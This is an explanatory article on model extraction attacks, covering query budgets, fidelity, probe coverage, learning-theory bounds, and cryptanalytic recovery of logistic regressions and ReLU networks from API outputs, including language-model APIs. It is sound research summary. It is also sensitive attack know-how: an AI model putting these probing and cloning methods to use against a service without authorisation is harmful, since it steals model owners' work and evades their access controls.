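# Query budgets and probe coverage: how much of a hidden system an extraction attacker can recover

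## What an extraction attacker does, and how success is measured

An extraction attacker tries to rebuild a hidden system from its answers to questions. The system may be a table of records, a collection of documents or a trained machine-learning model. Its owner lets outsiders send it questions through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which one program calls another), but doesn't let them see inside it. When the system is a model, security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers.

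An extraction attacker tries to rebuild a hidden system, called the target. Each input the attacker sends to the target is a probe, and the copy the attacker builds from the probes and their answers is the clone. The query budget, B, is the largest number of probes the attacker can send, whether the limit comes from price, a cap on requests, or fear of discovery.

Theorists often assume a perfect oracle, meaning a target that answers every probe faithfully, without noise or refusal. Faithful answers can still be factually wrong. If a directory lists a wrong telephone number, a perfect oracle returns that wrong number every time. Real services don't always answer this way, but the assumption isolates the effect of the number and choice of probes.

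Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand and what access they have. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between knowledge of the task (what a picture of a dog looks like), knowledge of the target (its architecture, training procedure or training data), and access (the number of queries and the detail of each response). Stealing the model file, or inferring its contents from a chip's power consumption, is a different attack.

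### An attack in four steps

The attacker first chooses the probes. In the largest experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the target sorted images into 1,000 classes and had been trained on a billion Instagram pictures, none of which the attacker had. The researchers used a tenth of ImageNet, a public image collection, as probes, or about 130,000 images. Other attackers start from pictures much closer to the target's training data, from unrelated pictures, or from no real pictures at all, using a program to generate the probes. The attacker can fix the list in advance or use adaptive probing, choosing each probe based on the answers so far. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes a common adaptive strategy, which is to ask about the inputs on which the current clone is least certain.

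Next the attacker sends the probes and stores the answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) represents the stored data as a set of N pairs, each containing an input and the target's response, where B limits N. The attacker has no other evidence except what they knew at the start.

The third step is to fit the clone. For a table, this means copying the pairs into a new table. For a model, it usually means training a new model with the target's answers as labels, and the training method can matter as much as the budget. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier of house-number photographs that was 97.4% accurate on test images. With 250 probes, ordinary training produced a clone that was 79.3% accurate. With the same 250 probes, a method that also learned from the many pictures the attacker held but never sent to the target reached 95.8%.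 Those extra pictures used none of the budget but still carried information about what house numbers look like.

The last step is to test the clone on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit it. These inputs and their frequencies form the test distribution. In the ImageNet experiment, the better of two clones built from 130,000 probes had the right class among its top five guesses for 84.8% of test images. The same kind of network reached 83.5% when trained on ImageNet's own labels, so querying the target added 1.3 points. With all 1.3 million images as probes, the clone reached 94.3%, compared with 97.2% for the target itself.

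### What a probe returns and what it costs

A classifier may return only the label of the most likely class, or it may add a confidence score for that label. It may also return scores for the top few classes or for all of them, or the logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. More detail generally helps the attacker, but sometimes very little. In the 130,000-probe experiment, clones trained on only the target's five highest probabilities did as well as clones trained on all 1,000.

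Some services also return an explanation of each answer, which can make a probe far more informative. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) cites an experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits in which the target returned gradients, numbers that show how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. The clone reached 95% accuracy with ten such probes, compared with 1,000 when the target returned only labels.

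Language models return text, and some also return probabilities for tokens, the word fragments they read and write. These probabilities have become harder to get. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, with a one-letter prompt. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) supplied token probabilities on request. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided probabilities for the top 20 tokens with GPT-4.1 but only the top 5 with GPT-5.2. Google withdrew the probabilities from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic never offered them for Claude.

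An attacker can copy much of a model's ability from its text even when the probabilities are withheld. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, trained a small language model on school mathematics, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then measured how much of that gain clones recovered. A clone given only the highest-scoring tokens along each prompt recovered 12%, one given the scores of all tokens recovered 56%, and one trained on the target's written-out solutions recovered 96%. The experiment used one small model and one subject, so the percentages may not carry over to other targets, but it shows that a probe that elicits a worked solution can help an attacker more than one that returns a complete set of probabilities for the next token.

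Because probes differ so much in content, the number of probes is only a rough measure of what an attacker can learn or must spend. Commercial services limit several quantities at once. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Rate limits*, a customer may send 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would use up the request allowance but only 2,000 of the tokens. The guide suggests packing several tasks into one request, so a single request can carry several probes. Google also caps spending for some Gemini customers, at $10 per ten minutes on the lowest paid tier. If a short probe costs one cent, that cap allows 1,000 probes in ten minutes. If attaching a long document raises the price to ten cents per probe, it allows only 100.

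Experimenters need to state what they count as a query because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, a service may run its model many times to produce one explanation. Oliynyk and colleagues note that a reported budget is only an upper bound on the queries needed, since a clone may stop improving long before the attacker has used it all. Most of the image-classifier experiments in their survey used fewer than 50,000 queries, though attacks that generate their own images often use millions.

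### Task accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Whether a clone is good depends on what the attacker wants it for. A thief who wants to stop paying for a service needs a clone that performs the same task well, while someone who plans a further attack on the target needs one that behaves like the target, including its mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals. In the definitions below, f(x) is the target's answer to input x and g(x) is the clone's.

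- Task accuracy is the probability that g(x) is the true answer, for an input x drawn from the task.
- Fidelity is the probability that g(x) = f(x), for an input x drawn from a stated test distribution.
- Functional equivalence requires g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x.

A faulty test for prime numbers shows the difference between them. Suppose the target classifies a whole number above 1 as prime unless it is divisible by 2, 5 or 7 and larger than that divisor. On the numbers 1 to 10, the target's only mistake is classifying 9 as prime, because it doesn't check divisibility by 3. An attacker might end up with any of these clones.

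| Clone | Task accuracy, 1 to 10 | Fidelity, 1 to 10 | Agrees with the target on every number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a correct test for primes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | No, it differs at 9 |
| B: calls 2 and every odd number above 1 prime | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | No, it differs at 15 |
| C: tries the target's three divisors in reverse order | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Yes |

Clone A suits the thief. Clone B looks like a perfect copy until someone asks about 15, which the target rejects as a multiple of 5. Clone C matches the target everywhere but runs its steps in a different order, and no set of probes could reveal that difference. Neural networks can also differ internally while behaving identically. For certain neurons, multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues therefore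 treat functional equivalence, rather than identical weights, as the most an attacker can recover from inputs and outputs.

For targets that compute with continuous numbers, researchers usually relax the requirement. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) accepts a clone whose relative error stays within a small bound ε, except with probability at most δ.

A fidelity figure means little without its test distribution. Clone B has 100% fidelity on the numbers 1 to 10 and 90% on the numbers 11 to 20. Jagielski and colleagues found a much wider gap in a classifier of clothing pictures, even though they gave the attacker exact details of the target's training. The clones agreed with the target on about 93% of ordinary test images but only 59% to 66% of random-pixel images, depending on which random choices in training the clone shared with the target. Low agreement on random pixels may not matter to a thief,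 since no customer sends them, but it does matter if an attacker claims to have recovered the target's whole function. For such claims, Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space as well as on ordinary data.

A fidelity score should also be reported with its query budget. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) reports fidelity at a fixed budget of 500 queries and treats the two figures as inseparable. Oksuz and colleagues would go further and plot fidelity against the number of queries, so that a reader can see whether the last thousand queries raised it.

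### Tables, known functions and trained models

How much an attacker can recover with a given query budget depends heavily on the kind of target. A table of independent entries is the hardest to copy with a given number of probes. In a company directory with randomly assigned extension numbers, for example, an attacker who learns Ms Adler's number learns nothing about Mr Brandt's.

The opposite extreme is a function of known form. If the attacker knows that a delivery firm charges a fixed fee plus a constant rate per kilogram, they can work out both numbers from the prices of two parcels of different weights, and then calculate the price of every other parcel. The pricing rule is an example of structure, which means a known rule or restricted form that makes some answers follow from others. The target in *Navigating the Deep* is a larger function of this kind, a neural network. The attacker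 knows its architecture and can read its raw outputs in full.

A trained model that generalises is harder to classify. It tends to give similar answers to similar inputs, so a clone can often guess correctly on inputs that nobody probed. But the attacker usually has no rule that makes those guesses certain, and a plausible pattern can fit every answer so far and still fail on the next, as clone B shows. The same model may also behave like a directory on some inputs. If a language model has memorised a telephone number from its training text, that number is an isolated fact, which a clone cannot reconstruct from skill at grammar or arithmetic.

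### Entry coverage and traffic coverage

When the target is a table, an attacker's progress can naturally be measured in two ways. Entry coverage is the share of the table's distinct entries that the probes have revealed. Traffic coverage is the share of the test distribution that falls on inputs whose answers the probes have determined, so entries that people ask for more often count for more.

Suppose the directory has ten names, and callers ask for them in these proportions: 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. An attacker with a budget of three probes gets 30% entry coverage and 70% traffic coverage by probing the three most popular names. Probing the three least popular names gives the same entry coverage but only 6% traffic coverage. The first clone is far more useful to a thief who wants to run a rival switchboard, but an attacker looking for one obscure employee may prefer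 the second.

If the attacker learns that the two most popular people share a telephone, one probe reveals both their entries. With the same budget, the attacker can then probe the first, third and fourth names and learn four entries, which together receive 80% of the calls.

Coverage is exact for tables and known functions, where each answer is either settled or open. It is less exact for a trained model, because the answer to an unprobed input may be almost predictable without being settled. Traffic coverage also differs from fidelity, because a clone can guess where it has no information and will sometimes be right. The formula for a clone's accuracy has to account for these correct guesses.

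In the ten-name directory, three probes cannot fill ten unrelated entries, however cleverly the attacker picks them, and only a larger budget removes that limit. Covering only 6% of traffic when 70% was available is the result of poor probe placement. The shared telephone removed part of the limit without extra probes. For any real target, the task is to find out which limits come from too few probes, which come from badly placed ones, and which disappear once the attacker knows the target's structure.

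## Why a perfect oracle says nothing about entries it is never asked

If an attacker has probed B of a table's N entries, a second table could have the same answers at those B entries and different answers everywhere else. The same probes would return the same replies from either table, so no analysis of the replies can show which table is the real one.

Adaptive probing doesn't get around this. The attacker picks the first probe before seeing any answer, so it is the same for both tables. The answer is the same too, so the attacker's rule picks the same second probe, and so on until the budget runs out. If the attacker chooses probes by coin toss, the argument applies separately to each possible sequence of tosses. The transcript, which is the full record of probes and answers, is therefore identical for the two tables, and so is any clone built from it. Wherever the tables differ, that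 clone must be wrong about at least one of them.

A perfect oracle guarantees only that the answers the attacker receives are correct. If the attacker checks the clone against the transcript, the two will agree completely, whether the clone is right about all of the entries the attacker never queried or none of them.

### A table of 10,000 entries

Suppose someone fills a table of 10,000 entries by rolling a ten-sided die for each one, and an attacker sends 3,000 distinct probes. The attacker then knows 3,000 answers for certain. For each of the other 7,000 entries the clone has to guess, and one guess in ten will be right. The expected number of correct entries is

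3,000 + 7,000 × 1/10 = 3,700,

or 37% of the table. Luck changes this very little. The standard deviation is about 25 entries, so nearly every such clone gets between 3,625 and 3,775 entries right. But the attacker can't tell the 700 or so lucky guesses from the 6,300 wrong ones.

A cleverer guessing rule wouldn't help. The transcript is consistent with 10^7,000 equally likely tables, and at each unprobed entry, each of the ten answers appears in exactly a tenth of them. A clone that always guesses 7 therefore does as well on average as one that runs the transcript through a neural network. Only probing new entries raises the expected score, and each such probe adds 0.9 of a correct entry, because it replaces a guess that was already right 10% of the time.

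The 37% is an average over randomly filled tables. The attacker can guarantee only 30% for every possible table, because for any set of 7,000 guesses, some table fits the transcript and makes every guess wrong.

### One exception among a million

Many real targets give one routine answer to almost every input, and the hard part is finding the rare input that gets a different one. Suppose a door controller accepts one code out of N and rejects the rest. Each rejection rules out only the code the attacker just tried.

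Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that whatever order an attacker tries N possible codes in, some code takes N − 1 queries to identify. Her proof uses an imaginary opponent who answers the attacker's questions without having chosen a code in advance. The opponent answers "no" to each code the attacker tries and crosses it off a list of those still possible. While at least two codes remain, any of them could be the real one, so the attacker can't safely name it. Getting the list down to one code takes N − 1 queries. Every answer is consistent with that last code, so an ordinary controller with that code would have replied in the same way.

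A membership query tests whether an input belongs to a hidden set, here the set of accepted codes. If the controller might accept no code, the attacker needs all N queries, because after N − 1 rejections the last code may or may not work.

With N = 1,000,000, the attacker needs 999,999 queries in the worst case. If the owner picked the code at random, the attacker needs about 500,000 on average, and 10,000 distinct probes have only a 1% chance of finding it. Failing to find a code is therefore weak evidence that none exists. An attacker who initially assigned a 50% probability to the controller accepting some code should still assign 49.7% after 10,000 rejections.

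Yet a clone that rejects everything agrees with the controller on 999,999 of the million inputs, a fidelity of 99.9999% if the test distribution weights all inputs equally. This clone is useless to a burglar and would do badly on realistic traffic, since people who know the code type it far more often than any other. If nine attempts in ten use the correct code, the clone's fidelity is 10%. A backdoor in a trained model can be the same kind of exception, since it changes the model's behaviour only when a secret trigger appears in the input.

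The code is hard to find even when the attacker knows that the target follows a short rule. Suppose an alarm has 20 switches and sounds only when all 20 are in one particular combination of positions. The rule takes one line to write down, but there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible rules, one for each combination. Each silent trial rules out only one of them, so the attacker may need 1,048,575 trials. Angluin proved the same N − 1 bound for any collection of N hidden sets in which every two sets have the same intersection. A short description makes a target easier to copy only if the answer to one probe rules out many of the possible targets.

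### Systems with memory

A table returns the same answer every time someone queries the same entry. In many other systems, the response depends on earlier inputs. A cash machine, for example, pays out only after someone enters a PIN. The standard model of such a system is a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. A probe is a sequence of inputs that starts from a reset. Sequences can be any length, so there are infinitely many possible probes.

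MIT OpenCourseWare introduces the problem with a box that has two buttons and a light. During an hour of pressing, button 0 has always turned the light off and button 1 has always turned it on. A two-state machine would explain this, but so would a larger machine that behaves differently only after someone presses button 1 four times in a row, if nobody did that during the hour.

Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any finite experiment on a machine, however long, a different machine would have given the same results. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a short version of the argument. If the longest sequence tried has L inputs, another machine can match the first one for L inputs and then behave differently. Similarly, lecture notes from the University of Warsaw state that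 infinitely many regular languages (the sets of strings that finite state machines can recognise) fit any finite set of answers to membership queries.

If the attacker knows an upper limit on the number of states, a finite experiment can identify the machine's behaviour, but it may be impractically long. Moore's example was a combination lock. Such a lock might have ten keys, open after the right six digits, jam after any wrong digit until someone resets it, and give no sign of progress. It needs only eight states: one for each number of correct digits from zero to five, one for open and one for jammed. But there are a million possible codes, so an attacker who knows all this may still need 999,999 attempts. Each extra digit adds one state and multiplies the number of codes by ten. The lock is secure because it gives no sign of progress. If it clicked after each correct digit, the attacker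 could find the digits one at a time, in at most 60 attempts.

### Checking a clone against a machine with extra states

Engineers face a similar problem in conformance testing, where they check whether a device follows its specification. They know the full specification but can examine the device only through its inputs and outputs. An attacker who has built a clone can use the same tests, with the clone as the specification and the target as the device.

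Because no finite set of tests can rule out every faulty device, the tester has to state in advance which devices the tests should cover. The usual choice is all machines with at most k more states than the specification. Vaandrager, in *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness*, explains the classic procedure for this, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow discovered independently. Each test has three parts:

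1. a sequence that takes the specification to one of its known states
2. any sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs
3. a sequence whose outputs help to identify the state that the device has reached

The specification in Vaandrager's example has three states and two inputs, a and b. The empty sequence reaches the first state, a reaches the second and b reaches the third. The sequence aa distinguishes the states because it produces the outputs 01, 10 and 00 respectively. If the device has no extra states (k = 0), four tests are enough: aaaa, abaa, baaa and bbaa. One faulty three-state device in the example gives correct outputs for the first two inputs of aba but a wrong output for the third, so the test abaa detects the fault.

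In the second part of the procedure, the tester has to try every sequence of inputs, because any of them could lead to an extra state. In this example, each additional state doubles the number of tests.

| Extra states allowed (k) | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 4,194,304 |

With ten inputs instead of two, each additional state would multiply the number of tests by about ten.

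Vaandrager and Melse argue that a tester usually has no good reason to assume that k is small. Each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. If the device in the example had ten such variables that the specification lacked, it could have 3,072 states instead of three, and the number of tests given by the table's formula, 2^(k+2), would have 925 digits.

Vaandrager and Melse limit how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are. They assume that the device can reach each of its states through one of the sequences from the first part of the procedure, followed by at most k more inputs. Under this assumption, the classic tests cover much larger machines than their inventors claimed. In the three-state example, the 4,096 tests for k = 10 cover machines with up to 4,095 states, whereas the older guarantee stopped at 13. They also found counterexamples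 showing that three well-known methods that produce smaller sets of tests lack this broader coverage.

The new guarantee suits accidental bugs, which may well create many extra states close to the known ones. It is less useful against someone who deliberately hides a behaviour, because they can put it behind a longer sequence than the tester will try. The number of tests still grows exponentially with k, so a tester can't just raise k until such a sequence becomes unlikely.

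### What an equivalence oracle would add

All of these limits assume that the attacker can only ask about one input, or one sequence, at a time. Learning theorists have also studied a more powerful kind of question, the equivalence query. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes a learner who can show a teacher a complete guess at the hidden machine and ask whether it is right. If the guess is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, an input on which the guess and the hidden machine disagree.

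A learner that can make both kinds of query can identify a finite state machine exactly, without knowing in advance how many states it has. Angluin published an algorithm for this, now called L*, in 1987. The learner uses membership queries to work out which input sequences lead to different states, builds the smallest machine that fits, and submits it as an equivalence query. Each counterexample exposes at least one missing state, which the learner then investigates with more membership queries. For the box with the light, the learner would submit the two-state machine and get back a sequence with four presses of button 1 in a row, which an hour of pressing had missed. L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

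With the six-digit lock, a learner who submits a machine that never opens immediately receives the correct code as a counterexample, since that is the only input on which the two machines differ. If the teacher answered only "yes" or "no", without giving a counterexample, the learner could again need 999,999 queries, as Angluin proved for hidden machines of this kind.

The learner must also be free to submit a useful guess. Suppose the rules required every guess to be a machine that opens for exactly one code. If the learner submits one that opens for 123456, the teacher can return 123456 as the counterexample, which rules out only that code. When the learner can submit any guess, a strategy described by Angluin never needs more than about log₂ N equivalence queries to choose among N possible targets, or at most 20 for a million. The learner submits a guess that gives, for each input, the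 answer that most of the remaining possible targets would give. A counterexample is an input where this majority answer is wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining targets. The strategy is hard to compute because, for most kinds of target, the list of possibilities is far too long to store.

Even an equivalence oracle would barely help an attacker copy the table of 10,000 random entries. An attacker who guessed every entry would get about 1,000 right and need a counterexample for each of the other 9,000. Counterexamples save much work only when correcting one mistake reveals something about other entries.

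### Random testing as a substitute

Commercial services don't offer equivalence queries, so the closest an attacker can get is to send random inputs to the target and compare its answers with the clone's. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the attacker accepts the clone.

Angluin bounds the chance that this procedure accepts a bad clone. If the clone is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the distribution from which the attacker draws inputs, the chance that q independent draws all miss its mistakes is at most (1 − ε)^q. Drawing ln(1/δ)/ε inputs is enough to keep that chance below δ. For an error rate of 0.1% and a 1% risk of accepting a bad clone, that comes to 4,606 inputs.

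An attacker who tests a series of improving clones runs this risk with each test, so keeping the total risk at 1% requires dividing it among the tests. The attacker could allow 0.5% for the first test, 0.25% for the second, and so on, halving the allowance each time. The first test then requires 5,299 inputs and the tenth requires 11,537.

A clone that passes is probably approximately correct, the standard term for a result that has a small error rate with high probability. This is much easier to achieve than an exact copy. With 20-digit binary codes, an attacker may need 1,048,575 membership queries to identify the one correct code, but about 3,700 correctly labeled random samples are enough to produce a clone with at most 1% error, with 99% confidence. That sample will probably include every code that makes up more than 0.5% of the traffic. If the correct code isn't in the sample, the attacker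 can name any unseen code instead. The clone will then be wrong about those two codes, which together will probably make up no more than 1% of the traffic.

A clone can therefore pass random testing and still miss the exception. To have a 99% chance of hitting one particular input among a million by random draws, an attacker needs about 4.6 million draws, more than it would take to try every input once. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the attacker sampled from. If the target's real users send different inputs, the clone may be wrong much more often on those.

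### The premise of independence

All of these results depend on which targets the attacker still considers possible. The transcript settles an entry if every possible target that fits the transcript gives the same answer for that entry. In the two-table argument, the entry remains open because the attacker can't rule out either table. If the attacker had known from the start that the second table was impossible, the argument would fail.

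That argument shows only that the attacker can't be certain about an unprobed entry. The stronger claim, that the answers give no information about it, requires unprobed entries to be independent of probed ones, meaning that learning the answers doesn't change the probabilities for any other entry. The table filled by rolling a die meets this condition, because each unprobed entry has a one in ten chance of being a 7 both before and after the 3,000 probes.

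The door controller's entries are not quite independent. If the attacker knows that exactly one code works, each rejection makes the remaining codes slightly more likely. After 10,000 rejections, the chance for each remaining code has risen from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 990,000, which is too small a change to help much. In the delivery firm's price list, with its fixed fee and constant rate per kilogram, the dependence is so strong that two answers determine all the others.

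## How known structure lets a few probes settle many answers

Two probes are enough to copy the delivery firm's price list, whether it has a thousand entries or a million. The minimum number of probes depends on how many targets fit what the attacker already knows.

### The counting bound

Suppose the attacker knows that the target is one of M possibilities, and each probe returns one of r answers. One probe has r possible outcomes, two probes have at most r², and B probes have at most r^B. Adaptive probing doesn't change this, because each new probe depends only on the answers so far. If r^B is smaller than M, at least two possible targets produce the same transcript. To be sure of identifying the target, the attacker therefore needs

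B ≥ log M / log r.

For a table of 10,000 independent entries with ten possible values each, M is 10^10,000 and r is 10, so the attacker needs 10,000 probes, one for every entry. Now suppose that each entry is the last digit of the sum of some of 20 secret digits, and the attacker knows which digits go into each sum. Only 10^20 such tables exist, so the bound falls to 20. If 20 of the entries each depend on a single, different secret digit, the attacker can probe those and calculate the other 9,980.

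The bound also depends on how much information each answer contains. If the target depends on 20 secret numbers of six digits each, M is 10^120. The attacker then needs at least 20 probes if each answer has six digits, 120 if it has one digit, and 399 if it is only "yes" or "no".

An attacker can't always reach the bound. For the door controller with a million possible codes, the formula gives 20 probes, far fewer than the 999,999 the attacker may need. An attacker gets close to the bound only if the answers to each probe divide the remaining targets into groups of similar size.

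### Solving for a logistic regression

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how cheaply an attacker can copy a model whose formula is known. Their simplest target was a logistic regression, a standard method of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It describes each input by d numbers, called features, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

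p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β)).

The attacker can reverse the conversion, since ln(p/(1 − p)) equals the total inside the brackets. Each exact probability therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs exactly d + 1 probes, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

For example, suppose a spam filter uses two features: the number of links in an email (x₁) and the number of times it mentions the recipient's name (x₂). The attacker sends three emails.

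| Probe (x₁, x₂) | Probability of spam | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 20% | β = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 |
| (1, 0) | 50% | w₁ + β = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | w₂ + β = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197 |

The solution is β = −1.386, w₁ = 1.386 and w₂ = −0.811. The attacker can now calculate the filter's answer for any email. For an email with three links and one mention of the name, the total is 3 × 1.386 − 0.811 − 1.386 = 1.961, which gives a probability of 87.7%.

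Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on several data sets and copied each one with d + 1 queries, where d is the number of input features. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the clones agreed with the targets on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used to train the model, since more data doesn't add unknowns.

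The same approach works on small neural networks, but with less certainty, because the equations are no longer linear. The attacker doesn't know in advance how many probes will be enough, and the solving program may return a wrong solution. One network in the study had 2,225 unknown parameters and returned five probabilities per query. With 1,112 queries, the clone agreed with it on 98.2% of test data and 94.3% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, the clone agreed with it on more than 99.9% of both.

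All of this assumes that the attacker has the right formula. Three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution whatever the target does, so a perfect fit to the three emails doesn't show that the formula is right. If the spam filter never counts more than two links, it gives the same three answers, but its probability for the email with three links is 64% instead of 87.7%. A fourth probe could expose the mistake. When attackers don't know the type of model, Tramèr and colleagues suggest solving for several types and testing each solution on further inputs. The attacker can use the same stored answers for every type, so trying more types requires no extra queries. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to infer which type of regression Amazon's service used.

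### Labels and rounded scores

If the spam filter returns only the label "spam" or "not spam", with the threshold at 50%, each answer gives an inequality instead of an equation. A "not spam" for an email with no links and no name shows only that β isn't positive. The attacker also can't learn the scale of the three numbers from labels, because doubling all three changes every probability except 50% but doesn't change any labels. At most, the attacker can recover the boundary between the two labels, by searching between emails that get different labels. For the same logistic regressions, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to do this, 50 times as many as with probabilities. For regressions with more than two classes, they needed 26,000 queries on average to exceed 99.9% agreement, compared with 260 when the target returned probabilities.

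Rounded probabilities fall between these extremes, and how much rounding hinders the attacker depends on which emails they probe with. If the filter rounds to whole percentages, a reported 50% means that the total inside the brackets lies between −0.02 and 0.02, while a reported 99% means that it lies between 4.18 and 5.29. An attacker therefore learns more from emails the filter is unsure about. In the experiments, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the clones were still much better than those built from labels.

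### Recovering a ReLU network from its kinks

A neural network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. As the input to a ReLU network moves in a straight line, the output changes in straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off.

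Suppose a network has one input and one unit, and computes f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) + 1. Its output is 1 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each increase of 1 in x. The kink shows that the unit switches at 2, and the change of slope, 6, is the product of the weights into and out of the unit. The attacker can't tell whether these weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, but either pair makes a functionally equivalent clone.

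The attacker also needs to know which side of the kink the unit is active on, which researchers call the unit's sign. This can't be determined from the change in slope alone, because a unit active below 2, 3 × max(0, 4 − 2x), would also change the slope by 6. In this network, the output is flat below 2, so the unit must be active above 2. In a larger network, this is harder to determine because other units add slopes of their own.

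Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) in four steps:

1. Move along a random line through the input space and find the kinks. If two points have exactly one kink between them, the attacker can extend the straight segment at each point and calculate where they cross.
2. At each kink, move the input slightly in each direction and measure the change of slope. The ratios between these changes give the ratios between the unit's incoming weights.
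3. Find the unit's sign by sending inputs that hold every other unit at zero.
4. With the first layer known, solve linear equations for the second.

One extraction attack needed about 150,000 queries for a handwritten-digit classifier with 12,500 parameters and 1.2 million for one with 100,000, roughly 12 queries per parameter in both cases. The clones of the smaller network agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images, and those of the larger one disagreed on two.

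*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to deeper networks. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the second layer, recover it, and continue to the output.

| Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 92 |
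| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 206 |

For the network with one hidden layer, this attack used about 2.5 times as many queries as the earlier one, but it reduced the copy's largest output error from about 34 to less than one ten-millionth.

Finding the signs in networks with several hidden layers had taken exponential computing time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a faster method, which determines each unit's sign by a vote across many kinks. The researchers tested it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units. Using 200 kinks per unit, they got the sign wrong for only three units in the seventh hidden layer, and each unit took about four minutes.

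These attacks need raw outputs, but may not need all of them. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers PReLU networks, in which a unit multiplies negative results by a learned number instead of replacing them with zero. The number of queries stays polynomial when the target returns only its m highest scores, and the value of m makes no significant difference.

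### Networks that return only labels

The attack is much harder without any scores, and the counting bound gives a rough idea of how much. The network with 100,480 parameters has 128 hidden units, and the scale of each unit's weights doesn't matter, so the attacker has to determine 100,352 numbers. If each number is 64 bits, the attacker needs at least 100,352 queries when each answer is also 64 bits, and at least 6.4 million when each answer is one of two labels.

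In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues described the first attack that can in theory recover the whole function from labels. The number of queries it needs doubles with each additional unit, but they still copied networks with up to 100,000 parameters in several hours. A network can have that many parameters but few units, because a single unit connected to a 32 × 32 pixel colour picture has 3,072 incoming weights.

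In 2025, a team that included Nicholas Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir presented an attack designed to avoid this exponential growth. Ito, Miura and Todo explain how it works in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). The attacker can't see kinks in the output but can find the decision boundary, where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces, and it bends where a unit switches on or off. The attacker follows the boundary to a bend, then measures the boundary's direction on each side of it. After finding several bends that belong to the same unit, the attacker can work out the unit's weights, except for the sign.

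The team's own method of finding the signs combined results from 100 to 1,000 bends per unit. They had tested it on trained networks only with access to the target's internal calculations. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, replaced it with a calculation that reuses bends the attacker has already collected and needs only about 50 per unit. They then carried out what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the clones agreed with them on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures of digits or clothes.

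Other researchers have made parts of the attack faster or more accurate. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, including on LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves sign recovery, but its experiments use images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels.

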